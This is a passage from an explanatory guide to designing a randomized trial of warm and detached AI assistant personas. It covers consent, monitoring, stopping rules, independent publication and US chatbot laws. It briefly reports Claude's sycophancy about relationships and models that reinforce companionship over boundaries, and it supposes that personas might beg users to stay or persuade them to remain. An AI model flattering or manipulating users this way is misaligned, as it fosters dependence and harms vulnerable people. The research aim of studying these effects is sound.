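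Such tests can lead to improvements. Anthropic later identified the situations in which Claude was most sycophantic about relationships and wrote training examples for them. The rate of sycophancy in relationship guidance halved between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Two research benchmarks look at companionship more directly. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses 368 prompts and classifies replies as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or neither. All the models it tested reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025), written partly by Google DeepMind researchers, used simulated users to test for 14 human-like behaviours. Most of the behaviours first appeared after several exchanges, so a test of single replies would have missed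 them. The team also confirmed with 1,101 people that the behaviours predicted how human-like the models seemed.

Companies should test the persona as users will experience it. Anthropic ran its suicide and self-harm tests without Claude's system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies, but a test like that would miss a persona created by a system prompt. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* recommends matching the test to the product, checking automated graders against human experts, and counting both needless refusals and harmful replies as failures.

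Simulated conversations can show whether a persona begs users to stay, discourages them from seeing friends or misses a suicide risk. They can't measure welfare, because a simulated user has no life that could get better or worse over six months. Even real conversations reveal little about lasting effects. In 2025, Anthropic found that people's language usually became more positive during emotional conversations with Claude, but the UK trial found a similar lift in mood with no detectable gain after a month.

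The company should set pass marks before running these tests, and rerun the tests whenever it changes a persona. Once the personas pass, about fifty volunteers should use each one for two weeks in a pilot, mainly to test the surveys and the arrangements for reaching a clinician. A common failure is to fix a problem found in the pilot and start the trial without checking what else the fix changed.

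### Asking for consent

Participants need to know the risks, but if they know which result the researchers expect, they may adjust their answers. A consent form could say:

> We are studying how an assistant's style affects people's daily lives and relationships. A computer will choose your assistant's style at random. You may grow attached to your assistant, use it more than you would like, or find it less comforting than you hoped. This version of the assistant will close on June 30.

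The consent form leaves out the hypothesis and doesn't name the two personas. It warns participants about attachment, which may lead them to look for it, but everyone reads the same warning, so much of that effect should cancel out when the two groups are compared. A more serious objection is that people haven't fully consented if they don't know what the researchers are comparing. The ethics board should approve the omission, and researchers should explain it afterwards and let people withdraw their data.

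The company should ask for consent separately from the terms of service, and users who decline should keep their ordinary assistant. The assistant shouldn't ask people to join or stay. In the UK trial, participants discussed with the model each week whether they would continue, because the researchers were also studying its power to persuade. In a welfare trial, a persuasive persona could persuade people to stay who would otherwise have left, which would be unfair to them and would make the arms harder to compare.

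The evaluation should include lonely people, although some people will object to assigning them a persona at random because the detached version may deny them comfort and the warm one may make them dependent. Nobody yet knows which is better for lonely people over six months, so the researchers wouldn't be knowingly giving anyone the worse version. Excluding lonely people wouldn't protect them, because they could still use the product after its release. The researchers should watch them more closely and let them change persona on request, but analyse everyone's results under the persona they were first assigned. People already in crisis shouldn't take part, and the researchers should help them reach human support.

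The case for including minors is weaker. Both studies that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab excluded people who said they were under 18, as did the UK trial. But excluding teenagers leaves a gap in the evidence, because they already use these products. In September 2026, OpenAI offered $5 million for independent research on 13- to 17-year-olds. In *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), it asks applicants how they will obtain consent and age-appropriate assent (the teenager's own agreement), and how they will respond if a participant reveals harm or imminent risk.

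Requiring parental consent may exclude some of the adolescents it is most important to study. In Kim and colleagues' study, those who preferred the relational chatbot had poorer family relationships, and adolescents with the most difficult homes may be the least likely to ask a parent to sign a consent form. With minors, a company could start with observational studies or trials of protective features, such as reminders to take a break. Until a trial in adults has ruled out substantial harm, it shouldn't assign minors to a relationship-seeking persona for months.

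Outside testers can check how an assistant would respond to teenagers without exposing any children to it. Common Sense Media (2026) used accounts representing 13- to 17-year-olds to test Claude, which is for adults only. Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm, and held firm when they pushed back. Such tests do not show how a teenager would feel after months of using the assistant.

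### Monitoring people and deciding when to stop

The UK trial's "Report Harm" button ended the conversation and alerted the researchers. A company should copy it, but someone who is slowly becoming dependent may enjoy every conversation and never press it. Researchers can identify some of these people with monthly questionnaires if they decide in advance which scores will prompt a call from a clinician.

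Some participants will have crises whichever persona they use. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. In a study arm of 1,850 similar people, that would be about three people in any week. The company therefore needs clinicians on call from the first day, and one such conversation isn't by itself evidence against a persona.

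Detecting these crises means monitoring private conversations. Automated classifiers protect privacy better than human readers. In the observational study that OpenAI describes, classifiers labeled nearly 40 million interactions without human readers, and the researchers kept only the labels. But the classifiers' mistakes are hard to find if nobody can read the conversations. Researchers should ask participants for separate consent to let trained staff read a sample of their chats, and let those who refuse stay in the trial. They should also tell everyone beforehand that a clinician may read a conversation that suggests immediate danger.

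An independent board, rather than the product team, should review results during the trial and decide whether to stop it. Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. Three checks at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false alarm about 11% of the time. A common solution, the Haybittle–Peto rule, is to stop early only if p is below 0.001, which leaves the threshold for the final test almost unchanged. With 1,600 people per arm, an observed loneliness gap of about 0.10 standard deviations would justify stopping early under this rule, if scores correlate at 0.5 with those from before the trial.

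That threshold is strict for a trial concerned with safety, so the board should also be able to pause an arm on weaker evidence, such as several similar psychiatric crises. It shouldn't end the trial early just because the warm persona looks beneficial, since the appeal of warmth faded within weeks in the UK trial.

### Ending access and following up

Kirk and colleagues debriefed participants every week and gave them educational resources relevant to the subject they had been discussing. At the end, they explained the research's purpose and gave everyone resources on relationships between people and AI. Weekly debriefs reach people before a problem has had a month to get worse. They may also make a persona safer in the trial than it would be in a product without them, so a company that uses debriefs in its trial should consider keeping something similar after release.

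Of the UK participants, 93.2% said they had enjoyed the study. That suggests the researchers treated people well, but it is weak evidence about attachment, because those who enjoyed the conversations most may also have lost the most when the conversations ended.

Ending all access to a persona lets researchers measure whether distress fades, but letting participants keep it spares them a loss that the trial created. A company could announce the closing date at enrolment, remind participants a month before, and let them save their conversations. After the one-month follow-up, participants could choose either persona, unless the trial had found serious harm. Anyone badly distressed by the loss should be able to get the persona back sooner, with support from a clinician if the trial had found that persona harmful.

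Long follow-ups often fail because researchers lose touch with people once their accounts close. The company should collect separate contact details at the start and pay for the later surveys, including for people who left early.

### Publishing, and letting outsiders check

A company has good reason to study its own assistant, since it controls the persona and can change it if the results are bad. But it also profits from a popular product. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes the researcher Anka Reuel on companies' usage reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Preregistration and university partners help, but neither guarantees a sound analysis. The ChatGPT trial had both, and its two versions still reached different conclusions about voice.

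An outside team should therefore hold the record of who got which persona, run the main analysis and have a contractual right to publish. Anthropic has tried a version of this with usage data, described in its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, took part, and each studied its own questions using about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review the work only for privacy, accuracy, its own confidential information and details that would help people misuse Claude.

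Those are substantial freedoms, but the company still controlled the data. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the company chose partners it already knew and had the final say over what to share. It redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.33% of the categories in each study, and told the researchers why. It also published the data that the teams received. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from those data and failed.

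The arrangement doesn't yet suit a welfare trial. The researchers saw only categories that Claude had assigned, not the conversations themselves. Anthropic removed the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading categories. Each study also drew a fresh random sample, so nobody could follow the same user from January to June. The Oxford team's early finding that Claude's warmth was associated with more positive users, for example, doesn't show whether Claude cheered people up or cheerful people drew warmer replies from it. For a trial, outside researchers would need each consenting participant's surveys and usage records, linked by a code and stored where the company can't alter them.

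The company should commit to a publication date before the trial starts. If researchers publish only interesting or flattering results, readers will overestimate how good the personas are. Grant terms on publication differ. Anthropic announced $5 million in August 2026 for independent wellbeing evaluations, which recipients will publish as open-source projects. OpenAI encourages recipients of its teen grants to publish but doesn't require it.

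### What the law requires

Chatbot laws require much less than a welfare trial. Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026) reports that 11 US states had passed such a law by June 2026. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains that New York's law on AI companions has applied since November 2025 and requires safety protocols.

California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. Starting July 1, 2027, it will require companies that operate companion chatbots to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued and how they handle users' suicidal thoughts, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). The office will publish data from these reports.

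The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. An assistant that misses most crises will make fewer referrals than one that catches them, and a warm assistant may make more because people confide in it. An analysis by the California Legislature describes a version of the bill with regular independent third-party audits, but the final law doesn't include them.

Laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on January 1, 2027. Washington will require annual public reporting on help for users in crisis, according to BakerHostetler. Oregon will require annual filings and let people sue for $1,000 per violation. Both laws also cover engagement optimization and design, according to *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026). A company whose warm persona urges users to come back should take legal advice before testing it in either state. It should also ask whether a warm persona could make a general-purpose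 assistant count as a companion chatbot under the law. None of these four laws appears to require a company to measure its users' loneliness, dependence or wellbeing.

### An example plan

This plan is for a company deciding whether to make a warm persona the default for new adult users.

| Part of the trial | Plan |
|---|---|
| Participants | 5,550 adults who want an account and currently use AI assistants less than once a week. Recruit at least half from the loneliest third of applicants. Exclude people in crisis and help them reach human support. |
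| Arms | 1,850 people each: a warm, candid assistant; a detached, candid assistant; no assigned assistant, with free access after the final follow-up. |
| Length | Six months of use at will, with follow-ups one and three months after access ends. |
| Main outcomes | Loneliness and emotional dependence at six months, comparing the two personas as assigned. The margin for harm is 0.10 SD on each. |
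| Other outcomes | Time with people, wellbeing, depression, problematic use and minutes of use. |
| Safeguards | Two ethics reviews, a harm button, monthly screening, clinicians on call and full survey pay for people who stop using the assistant. |
| Stopping rules | An independent board reviews results at two and four months. It stops an arm if loneliness, dependence or depression is worse than in the other persona's arm at p < 0.001. It can pause an arm at any time after a serious event that the persona may have caused. |
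| Publication | An outside team publishes the results within six months of the last follow-up, whatever they are. |

If 30% drop out, about 1,295 people would remain in each arm. If the personas have the same effects and scores correlate at 0.5 over the six months, the trial would have at least an 80% chance of ruling out harm beyond the margin on both main outcomes.

The company would agree to this release rule before the trial:

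- **Make the warm persona the default** only if the 90% intervals rule out its being worse than the detached one by 0.10 SD or more, on both loneliness and dependence.
- **Keep the detached default and offer warmth as a setting** if the trial can't rule out that much harm on either outcome.
- **Withhold the warm persona** if the whole interval for either outcome lies beyond the margin, or if the board has stopped its arm for harm.
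- **Release neither as the new default** if people with both assistants end up clearly lonelier than those without one. The company should change the product and test it again.

The rule puts the burden of proof on the warm persona because the company can add warmth later without taking anything away from users, but withdrawing a persona can cause grief. A warm persona might well fail on dependence, because the UK trial found extra separation distress. The dependence questions should therefore cover loss of control and serious distress, so that mild fondness alone doesn't decide the result. After release, the company should keep 1% of new users on the other persona for a year and invite people in both groups to answer the same surveys.
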